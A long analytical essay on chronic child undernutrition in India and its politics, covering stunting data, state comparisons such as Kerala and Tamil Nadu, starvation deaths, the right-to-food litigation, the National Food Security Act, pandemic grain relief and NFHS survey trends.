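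The dispute affects India's ranking more than its basic problem. If healthy Indian children really are half a standard deviation shorter than the WHO median, the proper cut-off for stunting is 2.5 standard deviations below that median instead of 2. Assuming heights are normally distributed with a spread of 1.5 standard deviations, roughly what surveys find, this change would lower a stunting rate of 29 per cent to about 19 per cent, still about eight times the 2.3 per cent expected among healthy children. Panagariya's argument could make India's failure look smaller, but only an implausibly large correction would eliminate it.

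### When most children are short

Where many children are short, a stunted child looks ordinary, so the mother may see nothing wrong and not ask politicians for help.

*You Are What Your Parents Expect*, by Fan Wang, Esteban Puentes, Jere Behrman and Flávio Cunha, supports this idea with a model estimated on data from an experiment in Guatemala that gave some villages a protein supplement. As the first children in those villages grew taller, parents of younger children came to expect children to be taller, and fed them accordingly. By the sixth year, according to the model, these higher expectations accounted for 65 per cent of the difference in height between two-year-olds in villages with and without the supplement. The figure depends on the model's assumptions about how parents make choices, and Guatemalan parents may differ from Indian ones.

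Indian evidence is less direct. The Naandi Foundation, an Indian charity, surveyed families in 112 districts for its *HUNGaMA* report (2011), and 92 per cent of mothers said they had never heard the word "malnutrition". Some may have known the condition by another name. According to Drèze and Sen, people in Kerala reported more illness than those in any other Indian state, and people in Uttar Pradesh reported the least, although life expectancy there was about 25 years shorter than in Kerala. Americans reported even more illness. Drèze and Sen suggest that educated people are more likely to recognise an illness and seek treatment, while many rural Indians die of undiagnosed diseases.

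If the same is true of stunting, people in the places that most need a nutrition programme may demand it least. Publishing district averages would not be enough, because a parent has to learn that her own child is short. She could learn this by seeing her child measured or by living next door to taller children.

### Kerala

Kerala was one of India's poorer states when it overtook the others in health. Drèze and Sen compare it with India as a whole and with China, using 1976–81 figures for India and Kerala and 1984–85 figures for China.

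| | Kerala | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who could read | 71% | 26% | 56% |
| Men who could read | 86% | 55% | 82% |
| Women's life expectancy | 67.6 years | 52.1 years | 64.1 years |
| Men's life expectancy | 63.5 years | 52.5 years | 64.9 years |
| Women per 100 men | 103 | 93 | 94 |

In 1982, 1.5 per cent of Kerala's children aged one to five were severely undernourished, compared with 6.1 per cent in India as a whole, although Kerala's people did not eat more calories than other Indians. Kerala had public clinics across the countryside, and educated mothers made more use of them. It was also the only state where the Public Distribution System gave substantial support to rural people.

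Women's schooling has a long history in Kerala, whose advantage began under a monarchy, long before its people could vote. In 1817 Gouri Parvathi Bai, the queen of Travancore, now southern Kerala, declared that the state should pay the whole cost of educating its people. Parts of Kerala also had a tradition of inheritance through the mother, and lower-caste movements later demanded entry to schools and temples.

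But elected governments seem to have added a great deal. Malabar, Kerala's northern region, had been part of British Madras and was well behind Travancore in schooling and health when the two joined in 1956. It has since largely caught up, under governments that its people could vote out. In 1957 Kerala became the first Indian state to elect a communist government, and competing coalitions have since taken turns in office. The anthropologist Joan Mencher wrote in 1980 that if a rural health centre in Kerala went without staff for a few days, local leftists would lead a large demonstration at the nearest government office. An unstaffed clinic could thus create political pressure, much as starvation deaths did in Maharashtra.

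Keefer and Khemani explain this through credibility. Kerala's communists sent activists to organise poor voters around demands for schools and health centres, then provided the services, so voters had reason to believe the next promise. In Uttar Pradesh the Congress party won an average of more than 70 per cent of the seats in the early elections, and no rival built a similar reputation. In those decades Kerala spent more than three times as large a share of its budget on education and health as Uttar Pradesh did. Other explanations also fit. Literate voters read more newspapers, notice more illness and probably give daughters a fairer share of food, so Kerala's success cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

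### Tamil Nadu

Tamil Nadu is a useful second case because it had neither Kerala's communist governments nor its early lead in women's schooling. Its politics grew out of a movement against the privileges of Brahmins, the highest caste, and two parties from that movement, the DMK and the AIADMK, have governed the state in turn since 1967.

In 1982 Tamil Nadu's chief minister, M. G. Ramachandran, the founder of the AIADMK, greatly expanded an existing scheme of free midday meals, which soon covered children aged two to fifteen. The scheme was popular, though many economists dismissed it as an expensive way to win support. When the rival DMK returned to power in 1989, it kept the meals and added eggs, and later governments of both parties increased the number of eggs. This is the kind of direct benefit that Varshney expects poor democracies to favour, and competition between the parties improved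 it. India's Supreme Court later ordered every state to provide cooked school meals.

School meals, however, come too late to prevent most stunting. Girls who eat them may have healthier babies years later, and a national study by Suman Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found that mothers who had received free school meals had taller children. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project, which began in 1980 with some World Bank funding, was much less famous but better suited to reducing stunting. Village workers weighed children between six months and three years old every month. Children whose growth had faltered received extra food, usually for about 90 days, and their mothers learned about feeding and diarrhoea. Severe undernutrition fell faster in the project's areas than elsewhere, but the government had not chosen those areas at random, so other, better services may explain part of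 the difference.

Tamil Nadu also has a well-run public health service, which suggests that competition over noticeable benefits need not crowd out less noticeable ones. In Mani and Mukand's model, crowding out happens only when the two kinds of benefit compete for the same money and staff. In Tamil Nadu, the village centres that served meals to small children could also weigh them, so the popular meal programme may have made the little-noticed weighing cheaper to run.

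Prerna Singh (2015), in *How Solidarity Works for Welfare*, traces the success of Kerala and Tamil Nadu to a strong regional identity. She argues that people who think of themselves as Malayalis or Tamils are more willing to support schools and clinics that serve everyone, whereas politics in Uttar Pradesh divided people by religion and caste. This partly answers Varshney, since caste was at least as oppressive in nineteenth-century Kerala as in the north. Her explanation is hard to prove, because good public services may themselves make people proud of their state.

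### Does democracy neglect chronic hunger?

Comparisons between countries do not clearly support the idea that democracy helps the poor. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) that earlier studies had left out many dictatorships with good economic and social records, which made democracies look better by comparison. Once he corrected for this, for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide improvements in health, democracy had little or no effect. His result is an average, so some democracies could still have done very well and others very badly.

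According to 2026 survey results reported in South First's *Kerala records lowest child stunting among major states* (2026), stunting affected 20.1 per cent of young children in Kerala and 20.7 per cent in Tamil Nadu, compared with 29.3 per cent in India as a whole and 35.6 per cent in Bihar. All of these places hold competitive elections. A democracy can therefore reduce chronic undernutrition, and it appears to do so faster where poor people are literate and organised and where parties compete over services.

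Even the better states have not solved the problem. Tamil Nadu's wasting rate, 17.4 per cent, was barely below the national 19 per cent, while Kerala's was 10.9 per cent. Kerala's stunting rate, 20.1 per cent, is in the range that WHO calls "high" and has not improved in about a decade, having been 19.7 per cent in 2015–16. Keralans are quick to protest when a clinic has no doctor, but they have much less to protest about when a child is five centimetres too short.

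## Starvation amid full granaries and the right to food, 2001 to 2013

At the start of this century, India's government held a large grain surplus while newspapers were reporting starvation. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003), an article in The New York Times, described families in drought-stricken Rajasthan and Orissa (now Odisha) living on bark and grass, and said that thousands might already have died. Massing put the number of Indians who went to bed hungry at about 350 million and the government's surplus at more than 50 million tons. That was about 140 kilos for each hungry person, or more than eight months' supply at 200 kilos a year.

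The government responded to the drought with relief works, as usual. Drèze (2004), in *Democracy and Right to Food*, reports that close to four million labourers were on relief works and related programmes in rural Rajasthan in late June 2003. He thought the government did not dare take chances with a state election coming. But many poor families also went hungry when the rains were good, and very little of the surplus grain reached them.

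### How the stores filled up

The government acquired the grain by promising to buy wheat and rice from farmers at minimum support prices, which it announced each season. Merchants who wanted grain had to match these prices, or farmers would sell to the government instead. In the late 1990s the government raised support prices steeply. Stocks were about 18 million tons in 1998, close to the official reserve against bad harvests, and then rose past 50 million, as Sen noted in a speech that the news site India Together published.

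High prices also kept grain in the granaries. From 1997 the ration shops charged a low price to families whom officials had listed as poor and a higher price to everyone else. In 2000 the government raised the higher price to the full cost of buying, storing and moving the grain, and most families who had to pay it stopped buying. Some of them were very poor, but the official lists, which were full of mistakes, had left them out. Families on the lists often lacked the cash to buy a month's ration at once. The government eventually sold part of the surplus abroad for about what it charged the poor at home.

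If rice costs 8 rupees a kilo and a day's wage is 32 rupees, the labourer described earlier can buy 24 kilos with six days' wages. If a higher support price raises the market price to 10 rupees, the same wages buy 19 kilos, although no crop has failed and nobody has lost a job. A farmer who sells half a tonne gains 1,000 rupees, and one who sells 20 tonnes gains 40,000.

Sen thought this uneven division of the gains made the policy hard to attack. Large farmers lobbied for high prices, as did groups representing small farmers, who gained a little. Many anti-poverty activists agreed with them. The policy hurt more people than it helped, including landless labourers, slum dwellers and rural artisans, because they had to buy their food. Sen put the cost of the subsidy at about 210 billion rupees a year, much of which paid for storing the grain.

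### Starvation deaths in Kalahandi

By the time Currie studied Kalahandi, a district in western Orissa, for the doctoral thesis *Food Crisis, Administrative Response and Public Action* (1993), journalists had already reported starvation deaths, sales of children and government neglect there. Yet in 2001 People's Democracy, the weekly newspaper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), described Kalahandi as a district with a surplus of rice.

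Frontline's *Hunger and democracy* (2001) reports that Orissa's chief minister, Navin Patnaik, said tribal people in the state were dying because they ignorantly ate poisonous mango kernels, not because they lacked food. Hunger could still be the underlying cause, since people with enough rice have little reason to eat mango kernels. Officials can similarly deny starvation whenever a starving person dies of an infection, as most victims of earlier famines did.

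Dan Banik, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied Kalahandi for much of several years. He told Massing that he had found 300 starvation deaths there in six months, and cases in every Indian state in six years of newspaper cuttings. Kalahandi district had about 1.3 million people, so 300 deaths would raise its death rate for the year by about 0.2 per 1,000, too little to stand out in official statistics. The full toll of hunger was probably larger. If starvation accounted for only one in twenty of the deaths that hunger caused, as in Connacht in the 1840s, the total would be about 6,000, but nobody knows the ratio for Kalahandi. Banik thought the toll was far below that of a famine.

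In *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), Banik compared Kalahandi with Purulia, a poor, drought-prone district in neighbouring West Bengal that had a much better record of preventing starvation deaths. Both districts had the same national constitution and nutrition programmes, so the difference probably lay in how the states governed them. The Left Front, a coalition of left-wing parties that had ruled West Bengal since 1977, had redistributed land and given elected village councils a large part in running welfare schemes, and its party workers lived in the villages. In *Poverty, Inequality, and Democracy* (2011), Banik found that politicians and administrators in Orissa typically responded to hunger with short-term, populist measures and favours to supporters. With only two districts compared, other explanations remain possible, such as the seasonal work that labourers from Purulia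 could find on irrigated farms elsewhere in West Bengal.

Press coverage did not lead to lasting improvement in Kalahandi. Banik points out that political parties or their leaders control newspapers in many Indian states, so a government can dismiss a report of starvation as propaganda. The national programmes were also weakest where people most needed them. Banik found that the government's child-care centres, which feed young children and monitor their growth, served towns and nearby areas far better than remote villages.

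### Five deaths in Amlasol

West Bengal's record came into question in June 2004, when newspapers reported on their front pages that five people had starved to death in Amlasol, a village of 379 people in the state's western forests. *Hunger Reappeared*, a thesis chapter based on press archives and 2017 interviews in the village, reports that four of the five were Sabars, a forest people whom the British had classed as a criminal tribe. Most Sabar families had no land they could farm. They sold firewood, leaves and grass rope for 10 to 30 rupees a day, when rice cost 9 or 10 rupees a kilo. The nearest health centre was 28 kilometres away, and no bus ran from the village.

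The villagers then lost access to the forest as well, when paramilitary forces barred them from entering. Maoist guerrillas were active there, and the government suspected local people of helping them. The family of Samay Sabar, the first to die, had no card for cheap rations, and the ration shop opened irregularly. He had reportedly lived on leaves and other forest produce for six months.

Rubin (2011), in *The Politics of Starvation Deaths in West Bengal*, concluded that the fight against the Maoists turned chronic food insecurity into acute hunger, and that political patronage prevented local officials from relieving it. An opposition party controlled the village council responsible for Amlasol, but the village had elected a member of the CPI(M), the largest party in the state government. According to *Hunger Reappeared*, the council neglected Amlasol because the village had voted for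 the CPI(M), and the CPI(M) took little interest in an area that its rivals controlled. The elected councils that probably helped to protect Purulia could therefore leave a single village unprotected.

The deaths drew politicians to the village within days. A state minister visited on 12 June, and women stopped his car and took him to a house to hear their complaints. Another minister called the reports a media conspiracy, and the district's chief administrator thought the victims had died of disease. An opposition member of parliament offered money for roads and health centres. Protesters smashed up a local government office. On 8 July the Congress party forced a debate in the state assembly. The chief minister, Buddhadeb Bhattacharya, admitted that there was starvation in Amlasol, but he refused to discuss how the five had died because he thought the argument would distract from the real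 problem.

In a village of 379, five extra deaths are 13 per 1,000, slightly more than the rise of 12 per 1,000 in the hypothetical famine district. If hunger caused all five, Amlasol had something close to a famine, but one too small to show up in any state or district average. The publicity brought relief camps, sacks of rice, a second well and a mobile clinic, but one villager had not seen the clinic since 2008. In the People's Archive of Rural India's *hunger in the belly of the beast*, a Sabar man from the same district listed hunger among the things that alcohol made easier to forget.

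### Sen's reply to his critics

The reports of 2001–03 put Sen on the defensive. The environmental activist Vandana Shiva wrote that famine was returning to India and blamed free trade in food. Sen told Massing that "it would be a misapprehension to believe that democracy solves the problem of hunger". He stood by his claim that famines do not occur in democracies, and said he had often written about India's failure to feed its people.

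Sen's reply is fair. He had made the same distinction in 1982, and *Why Half the Planet is Hungry* (Sen, 2002), written before most of the criticism, warned that ordinary undernourishment was "not particularly politically explosive". Even Banik, whose evidence looked most damaging, thought Sen's theory fitted India rather well, because the country had avoided large-scale loss of life since 1947.

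But Sen's claim becomes harder to refute as the number of deaths required for a famine rises. If 300 deaths in Kalahandi and five in Amlasol count only as local crises, any number of such crises could occur without contradicting him. His theory should at least predict that they will stay small because the press and opposition will intervene. That happened in Amlasol, though only after people had died. CPIML's *democracy vis a vis famine and famine vis a vis starvation*, a left-wing party's response to the debate, objects instead that democracy means little without economic and social equality. This objection is closer to Sen's own complaints about the Indian elite than it may appear.

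### A subject missing from politics

Drèze tried to measure how little attention chronic undernutrition received. He reported a count of the opinion articles published between January and June 2000 in *The Hindu*, one of India's best English-language newspapers. Of about 300 articles, barely 30 dealt with social subjects such as education, poverty and gender, and none dealt with health or nutrition. The count covered only one newspaper over six months, and its news pages might have given a different result, but opinion pages are where writers argue about what the government should do.

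Drèze blamed a vicious circle in which poverty, illiteracy and discrimination kept most people from taking much part in politics beyond voting, so public policy neglected their needs and they stayed poor and uneducated.

He also distinguished going without meals from being undernourished. The share of households that did not get two square meals a day throughout the year fell from 19 per cent in 1983 to 3.3 per cent in 1999–2000, according to the National Sample Survey. Yet the share of underweight children fell only from 53 to 47 per cent between the National Family Health Surveys of 1992–93 and 1998–99. At one percentage point a year, Drèze calculated, India would need another 40 years to match China's level at the time, and rural girls would need about 80. Extreme hunger had not disappeared either. In one hamlet in Palamau, a district that had suffered badly in the drought of 1966–67,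 20 of the 21 households surveyed regularly skipped meals.

### The right-to-food case

In April 2001 the Rajasthan branch of the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, petitioned the Supreme Court. Indian courts allow such groups to sue on behalf of people too poor to sue themselves. The petitioners sued the central government, the Food Corporation of India, which stored the grain, and six state governments. They argued that the constitutional right to life obliged the authorities to give surplus food to starving people. They also complained that Rajasthan was not following its own Famine Code.

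The court widened the case to cover chronic hunger and every state. It kept the case open for years, issuing interim orders and checking how governments carried them out. In July 2001 the judges told the states to reopen closed ration shops within a week. On 28 November they turned the benefits of eight existing programmes into legal entitlements. Every state had six months to provide a cooked midday meal in primary schools, with at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein, on at least 200 days a year. The judges also ordered a working child-care centre in every settlement, and pensions for destitute old people by 1 January 2002.

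In May 2002 the court appointed two commissioners, one of them N. C. Saxena, a former senior official of the Planning Commission, to monitor compliance and report back. A year later it ordered ration shops to stay open throughout the month and display their hours, and ordered governments to apply the Famine Codes from May to July 2003 wherever conditions required. The Famine Codes order complicates Drèze's account of Rajasthan, in which democratic politics averted a famine without any law. The four million labourers were on relief works in the months the order covered, though the approaching election may well have mattered more.

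A campaign grew around the case. In January 2003 activists held a public hearing at Delhi University under the slogan "Give us food, give us water, or quit the government", according to People's Democracy's *Amartya Sen Stresses On Public Action To End Hunger* (2003). Sen, Drèze and Saxena attended, and starving workers described their situation.

### Why school meals came first

The court and the campaign gave chronic hunger some of the features that make famine politically dangerous. Nobody can name the day on which a child became stunted or the official who caused it. But if a state had to serve school meals by the end of May 2002 and a school served none in June, parents could see that the government had broken an order, and the petitioners could name the government responsible. Orders could also fail. Old people in Amlasol had been entitled to pensions since 2002, but one villager told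 the thesis's researcher that he had received nothing in 2004. Illiterate villagers who did not know about an order could hardly complain that officials were ignoring it.

Drèze noticed that two orders from the same day had very different results. In the first year after Rajasthan introduced school meals, the number of girls in the first grade rose by nearly 20 per cent. By late 2003 about 50 million children were receiving the meals, although Bihar, Jharkhand, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal had still not complied. The order for child-care centres had made no impact. Drèze attributed part of the difference to public pressure, because activists had campaigned for the meals in many states but had done much less about the centres. The difference also fits the theory of visible public goods, since a missing school meal is easier to see.

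The child-care centres, which could reach children early enough to prevent stunting, took longer to expand. In December 2006 the court ordered the government to raise their number to 1.4 million by the end of 2008, and entitled any settlement with at least 40 children under six to a centre within three months of demanding it. India had about 700,000 centres in 2005 and about 1.3 million by 2014. But opening a centre is easier than making it work well for a one-year-old, who eats at home and may live a long walk away.

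Drèze had reservations about letting judges make food policy, and he did not think a court could enforce a right to good nutrition. He gave the example of a girl who is undernourished because her family gives her less than her fair share. Her parents and the state are each partly responsible, but taking the parents to court would probably not help her. Judges can order meals or pensions because officials can count them, but they cannot usefully order an improvement in a child's growth.

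Legal rights can also change what people expect. Drèze compared ration shops in the north, where about half the grain meant for poor households seemed to end up on the black market, with those in the south, where losses were too small to show up in the statistics. In Bihar and Jharkhand, about 80 per cent of this grain disappeared. In Tamil Nadu, which had introduced free school meals decades earlier, even illiterate women from the lowest castes knew what their ration was and how to complain. Drèze objected to limiting cheap grain to families on the official poverty list because better-off villagers, who often sat on the committees that supervised the shops, then had no reason to care whether a shopkeeper cheated.

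### The National Food Security Act

Drèze argued in 2004 that Parliament should write specific food entitlements into law, because interim orders were temporary and the details were a matter for democratic politics. Congress, which returned to power that year at the head of a coalition, promised a food law before the 2009 election. An advisory council that included Drèze then proposed covering about three-quarters of the population, while the government's economic advisers worried about the cost and the amount of grain the government would have to buy. The government introduced the law by emergency decree in July 2013, less than a year before the next election, and Parliament passed it by early September.

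The National Food Security Act entitles about 800 million people, up to 75 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban population, to cheap grain. Each person can buy 5 kilos a month, at an initial price of 3 rupees a kilo for rice, 2 for wheat and 1 for coarse grains such as millet. The poorest households receive 35 kilos a month, regardless of size. The Act also provides free meals for children from six months to 14 years old, and for women during pregnancy and for six months after giving birth. Most pregnant women are entitled to at least 6,000 rupees in cash. If a government fails to supply the grain or meals, it has to pay an allowance instead.

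Five kilos of grain a month supply roughly 580 calories a day, about a quarter of the 2,400 that Indian officials have recommended for rural people. The subsidy is substantial for a labourer's family, which can spend the savings on other things. Measured by coverage and cost, the Act mainly provided cheap grain, with smaller provisions for the months when children fall furthest behind in height.

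Congress lost the 2014 election heavily. Few states had implemented the Act by then, and several already sold cheap grain under their own schemes, so many voters had no new benefit to thank the government for.

### Effects on diets

School meals improved what children ate. In *Child Welfare Programs and Child Nutrition*, Afridi (2010) recorded the food intake of primary school pupils in Madhya Pradesh, where the state was replacing take-home grain with cooked meals. Pupils' total intake of each nutrient rose by 49 to 100 per cent of the amount in the meal, so families did not cancel out the benefit by feeding them much less at home. The meals closed almost 30 per cent of the average pupil's calorie deficit and all of the protein deficit, at a cost of about three US cents per child per day.

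The best-known reform of the ration shops took place in Chhattisgarh, a poor state that separated from Madhya Pradesh in 2000. From about 2004 its government took the shops away from private dealers and gave them to village councils, cooperatives and women's groups. It delivered grain directly to the shops, paid shopkeepers enough to make an honest living, cut the price of rice and extended cheap rations to most rural households. The chief minister, Raman Singh, became known for cheap rice and won re-election in 2008 and 2013.

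Drèze and Khera (2015), in *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System*, estimated how much grain went missing by comparing how much the government released with how much households reported buying. In Chhattisgarh the missing share fell from about 52 per cent in 2004–05 to 9 per cent in 2011–12. Krishnamurthy, Pathania and Tandon (2017), in *Food Price Subsidies and Nutrition*, found that after the reforms, households in Chhattisgarh ate more pulses, animal protein, fruit and vegetables than households in nearby districts of other states. This was probably because cheap rice left them with more money for other foods.

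This result may not hold everywhere. *How Consumer Price Subsidies Affect Nutrition* (Kaushal and Muchomba, 2015) found that larger grain subsidies led poor households to eat more wheat and rice and less coarse grain, but did not improve their overall nutrition. Tarozzi's study of Andhra Pradesh, which found no effect on children's weight, also looked only at the price of rice. Chhattisgarh changed the price, reliability and reach of its ration shops together, so no one can tell which change improved diets.

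### Effects on children's growth

The evidence on growth is weaker. *School Meals as a Safety Net* (Singh, Park and Dercon, 2014) reports that children in Andhra Pradesh whose families had suffered a severe drought when the children were very young regained much of the weight and height they had lost if they later received school meals. But school meals come too late to prevent most stunting, though they may help prevent it in the next generation.

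For grain, one can compare the estimates by Drèze and Khera with stunting rates among children under five from the National Family Health Survey.

| | Missing grain, 2004–05 | Missing grain, 2011–12 | Stunting, 2005–06 | Stunting, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhattisgarh | 52% | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Bihar | 91% | 24% | 56% | 48% |
| India | 54% | 42% | 48% | 38% |

Stunting fell by 15 percentage points in Chhattisgarh, compared with 10 in the country as a whole, so better rations may have helped. But Chhattisgarh had also trained tens of thousands of village women as health workers in those years. Bihar cut its grain losses even more than Chhattisgarh did, yet its stunting rate fell by only 8 points. Bihar's reforms came late in the period, so they had less time to affect children's growth, and most of its households still had no latrine. The comparison cannot show what caused the fall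 in either state, but it shows that fixing the ration shops does not guarantee a rapid fall in stunting.

*Food, Hunger, and Nutrition in India* (2016) takes the most sceptical view, arguing that stunting in India has little to do with a lack of food and that the country should shift its focus from subsidised grain to improving diets and ending open defecation. Its case against relying on grain is strong, but the broader claim goes too far, given the gains from food supplements in Bangladesh and the disappointing results of the latrine trials.

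The Act's cash payment for pregnant women came closest to addressing the early causes of stunting, because it could help a young mother eat better and rest before her baby was born. It was among the last of the Act's promises the government acted on. The national scheme did not begin until 2017, and it paid 5,000 rupees instead of the promised 6,000, for the first child only.

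## Free grain, nutrition programmes and the record since 2014

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) under Narendra Modi won the 2014 election, and by the end of 2016 every state had implemented the National Food Security Act. The Covid-19 pandemic tested the law in 2020, and the government did much more in response than it had ever done about children's growth.

### The lockdown of 2020

On the evening of 24 March 2020, Modi announced that the whole country would shut down at midnight, less than four hours later, to slow the spread of Covid-19. Building sites, workshops and restaurants closed, and millions of migrant workers in the cities lost their wages at once. Many also lost their lodgings. Since trains and buses had stopped, large numbers set out to walk hundreds of kilometres to their villages, and television crews filmed them. On 8 May a goods train in Maharashtra killed 16 workers who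 had fallen asleep on the track.

This hunger began on a known date and had an obvious cause. Food was plentiful, but the workers had lost the income they needed to buy it. The Stranded Workers Action Network, a volunteer group that took calls from stranded migrants, reported in *21 Days and Counting* (2020) that half of some 11,000 workers had less than a day's food left, and that 96 per cent had received no grain from the government.

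The government acted much faster than Bihar's had in 1967. On 26 March 2020 the finance minister promised everyone covered by the National Food Security Act an extra 5 kilos of free grain a month for three months. Supplying 800 million people would take 12 million tonnes. The government had about 77 million tonnes in store, counting unmilled rice, more than three times the official reserve.

The free grain was least useful to migrant workers, because a ration card usually worked only at the shop where the family had registered, often in a distant village. In mid-May 2020 the government offered two months of free grain to 80 million migrants without usable cards, but the states handed out only about a third of the allotment. Drèze and the economists Reetika Khera and Meghana Mungikar estimated that the ration system left out more than 100 million people because the government still based its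 coverage on the 2011 census.

There was no sign of a famine, but hunger was widespread. In a survey for Azim Premji University's *State of Working India 2021*, 90 per cent of households said they had eaten less during the lockdown, and 20 per cent said six months later that their diet had not recovered. Volunteers who searched news reports counted about 970 deaths from the lockdown itself by July 2020, and attributed more than 200 of them to hunger or lack of money. That count must be incomplete. In September the labour ministry told Parliament that it had no figures on migrants who had died.

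### Free grain and elections

The government extended the emergency ration to November 2020, revived it in May 2021 during the second wave of infections, and kept it until December 2022. It then ended the extra 5 kilos but stopped charging for the ordinary 5 kilos that people already bought under the Act. If rice cost 30 rupees a kilo in the market, a family of five lost rice worth 750 rupees a month and saved 75 rupees at the ration shop. The smaller benefit kept the emergency programme's name, which begins with "Prime Minister", and in several states the grain came in bags printed with Modi's photograph.

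In November 2023, while campaigning in state elections, Modi promised to continue the free ration for five years. The cabinet approved the extension that month, about five months before the national election. Under the cabinet's terms, it covers 794 million people until the end of 2028, though The Wire's *India's Growth Story Has a Child Nutrition Problem* gives the end date as "up to 2029". The timing fits Cole and colleagues' finding that Indian voters reward help that arrives shortly before they vote.

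It is harder to show that the grain won votes. In *The BJP's Welfare Schemes: Did They Make a Difference in the 2019 Elections?*, Rajeshwari Deshpande, Louise Tillin and K. K. Kailash found that voters had become more likely to credit the central government for welfare programmes that state governments help to deliver. When the BJP was re-elected in Uttar Pradesh in 2022, reporters gave much of the credit to free rations. But most poor households in the state received the rations, so there were few similar families without them to compare. People who already liked the BJP may also have been more likely to say that it had helped them.

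The 2024 election is evidence against a large effect on voting. The BJP fell from 303 seats to 240 and lost its majority, although the free ration was in force nationwide. In Uttar Pradesh it fell from 62 seats to 33. Voters interviewed before the election most often named unemployment and rising prices as the main issue. The party might have lost more seats without the grain. But free grain no longer set the BJP apart, because Congress was promising 10 kilos a month, twice the existing ration.

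### The "new welfarism"

The economists Abhishek Anand, Vikas Dimble and Arvind Subramanian called this style of government "New Welfarism" in *New Welfarism of India's Right* (2020), an article in The Indian Express. Subramanian had been Modi's chief economic adviser until 2018. They argued that the government had worked hard to supply goods for families' private use, such as toilets, bank accounts, cooking gas, electricity and houses, but had paid less attention to primary education and basic health care. Such goods are fairly easy to deliver and count, and families know when they have received them and can credit the government.

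This fits both Mani and Mukand's model and Varshney's account of direct remedies for poverty. The Modi government also made it clear who was giving the benefits, through schemes named after the prime minister's office and payments straight into bank accounts.

However, some of these goods may help children to grow. The share of households without a toilet fell from 39 per cent in 2015–16 to 19 per cent in 2019–21, a change that those who attribute stunting to poor sanitation had wanted. Clean cooking fuel reduces smoke in the home, and a mother with her own bank account may have more say over food. The theory is about which programmes a government will choose, so it allows for popular programmes that also reduce chronic undernutrition. It predicts neglect where a child needs patient, repeated attention from a trained worker.

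### The nutrition mission

In March 2018 Modi launched POSHAN Abhiyaan, the national nutrition mission, with a budget of about 90 billion rupees over three years. It worked mainly through the existing child-care centres, known as anganwadis. Workers received phones for recording children's growth, visited homes to advise mothers about feeding, and held village events. The mission aimed to cut stunting by 2 percentage points a year, to 25 per cent by 2022.

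Early results were poor. Geographic Insights' *NFHS shows stunting increased in 'better-performing' Kerala, Goa* compared the first 22 states and territories in the fifth National Family Health Survey (NFHS) with the previous round. None had reduced stunting or underweight by 2 points a year, and in seven of them stunting, wasting and underweight had all worsened. Survey teams had finished in all 22 by January 2020, so the lockdown cannot explain the results. But the mission was less than two years old at the time, and most of the children had been born before it could have reached their mothers.

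Nationally, stunting was 35.5 per cent in 2019–21. In 2023–24, after the deadline had passed, it was 29.3 per cent, still 4.3 points above the target.

Limited funding explains part of the shortfall. In February 2015 the central government cut its budget for the child-care centres by about half. It restored most of the money later that year but asked the states to pay a larger share. In 2017 it set the cost of a child's daily supplementary food at 8 rupees. Its 2025–26 budget gave about 2,030 billion rupees to the food subsidy and about 220 billion to the centres and the nutrition mission. The gap per person is much smaller. The subsidy came to about 2,600 rupees for each person entitled to grain, and the nutrition budget to about 2,200 rupees for each of the roughly 100 million women and children registered at the centres. But the nutrition money also has to pay for staff, weighing and home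 visits.

By March 2021 the states had used only about 56 per cent of the money the centre had released for the mission. This supports the argument in Down To Earth's *Don't waste the future* (2026) that better execution could matter more than bigger budgets.

The centres also miss many children. The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Child Malnutrition* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, reported that 73.6 million of India's roughly 137.5 million young children were enrolled. Some of the rest come from families that can afford private care, but others live in remote villages.

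The ministry's evidence of success is more about activity than children's growth. It cites a 2021 World Bank survey of 11 states, which found that the mission's messages had reached more than 80 per cent of women and that 81 per cent of mothers fed their babies only breast milk for six months. The national survey of 2023–24 found that 55.8 per cent of babies under six months were exclusively breastfed, down from 63.7 per cent in 2019–21. The two surveys covered different places and may have asked different questions, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 81 per cent figure.

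Since July 2025 the centres have had to use facial recognition before giving out take-home rations, so that only registered people collect them. This may reduce theft, but identity checks have kept hungry people from food before. In 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died after officials cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Her mother said the girl had been asking for rice, while officials said she had died of malaria.

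### Six rounds of the National Family Health Survey

The NFHS is the main evidence on whether any of this helped children. The table uses the ministry's series for the first five rounds and the official fact sheets for the sixth, the International Institute for Population Sciences' *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026).

| Round | Fieldwork | Children measured | Stunting | Wasting | Underweight |
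|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFHS-1 | 1992–93 | Under 4 | 52.0% | 17.5% | 53.4% |
| NFHS-2 | 1998–99 | Under 3 | 45.5% | 15.5% | 47.0% |
| NFHS-3 | 2005–06 | Under 5 | 48.0% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| NFHS-4 | 2015–16 | Under 5 | 38.4% | 21.0% | 35.8% |
| NFHS-5 | 2019–21 | Under 5 | 35.5% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| NFHS-6 | 2023–24 | Under 5 | 29.3% | 19.0% | 31.8% |

In the latest round, severe wasting fell from 7.7 to 5.2 per cent, and the share of children aged 6 to 23 months with an adequate diet rose from 11.0 to 15.3 per cent. The Wire wrote that nearly two in five children were wasted, about twice the official rate. *NFHS-6*, Rai's report for Business Standard, repeated the previous round's wasting rate of 19.3 per cent.

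The first two rows are not comparable with the others, because they cover younger children and use the growth reference from before 2006. These changes account for the apparent rise in stunting between 1998–99 and 2005–06. *Trends in underweight, stunting, and wasting prevalence and inequality among children* (Karlsson, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied the current standards to children under three in each of the first four rounds. Stunting fell from 53 per cent in 1993 to 36 per cent in 2016, and underweight from 49 to 35 per cent. Wasting hardly changed, from 26 to 25 per cent, although the official series suggests that it rose. This comparison is also incomplete, because the 1992–93 teams did not record children's heights in five large areas, including Tamil Nadu and West Bengal.

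In 1993 stunting was 21 percentage points more common among the poorest fifth of children than among the richest fifth, and by 2016 the gap had grown by about 4 points.

### How to read the fall in stunting

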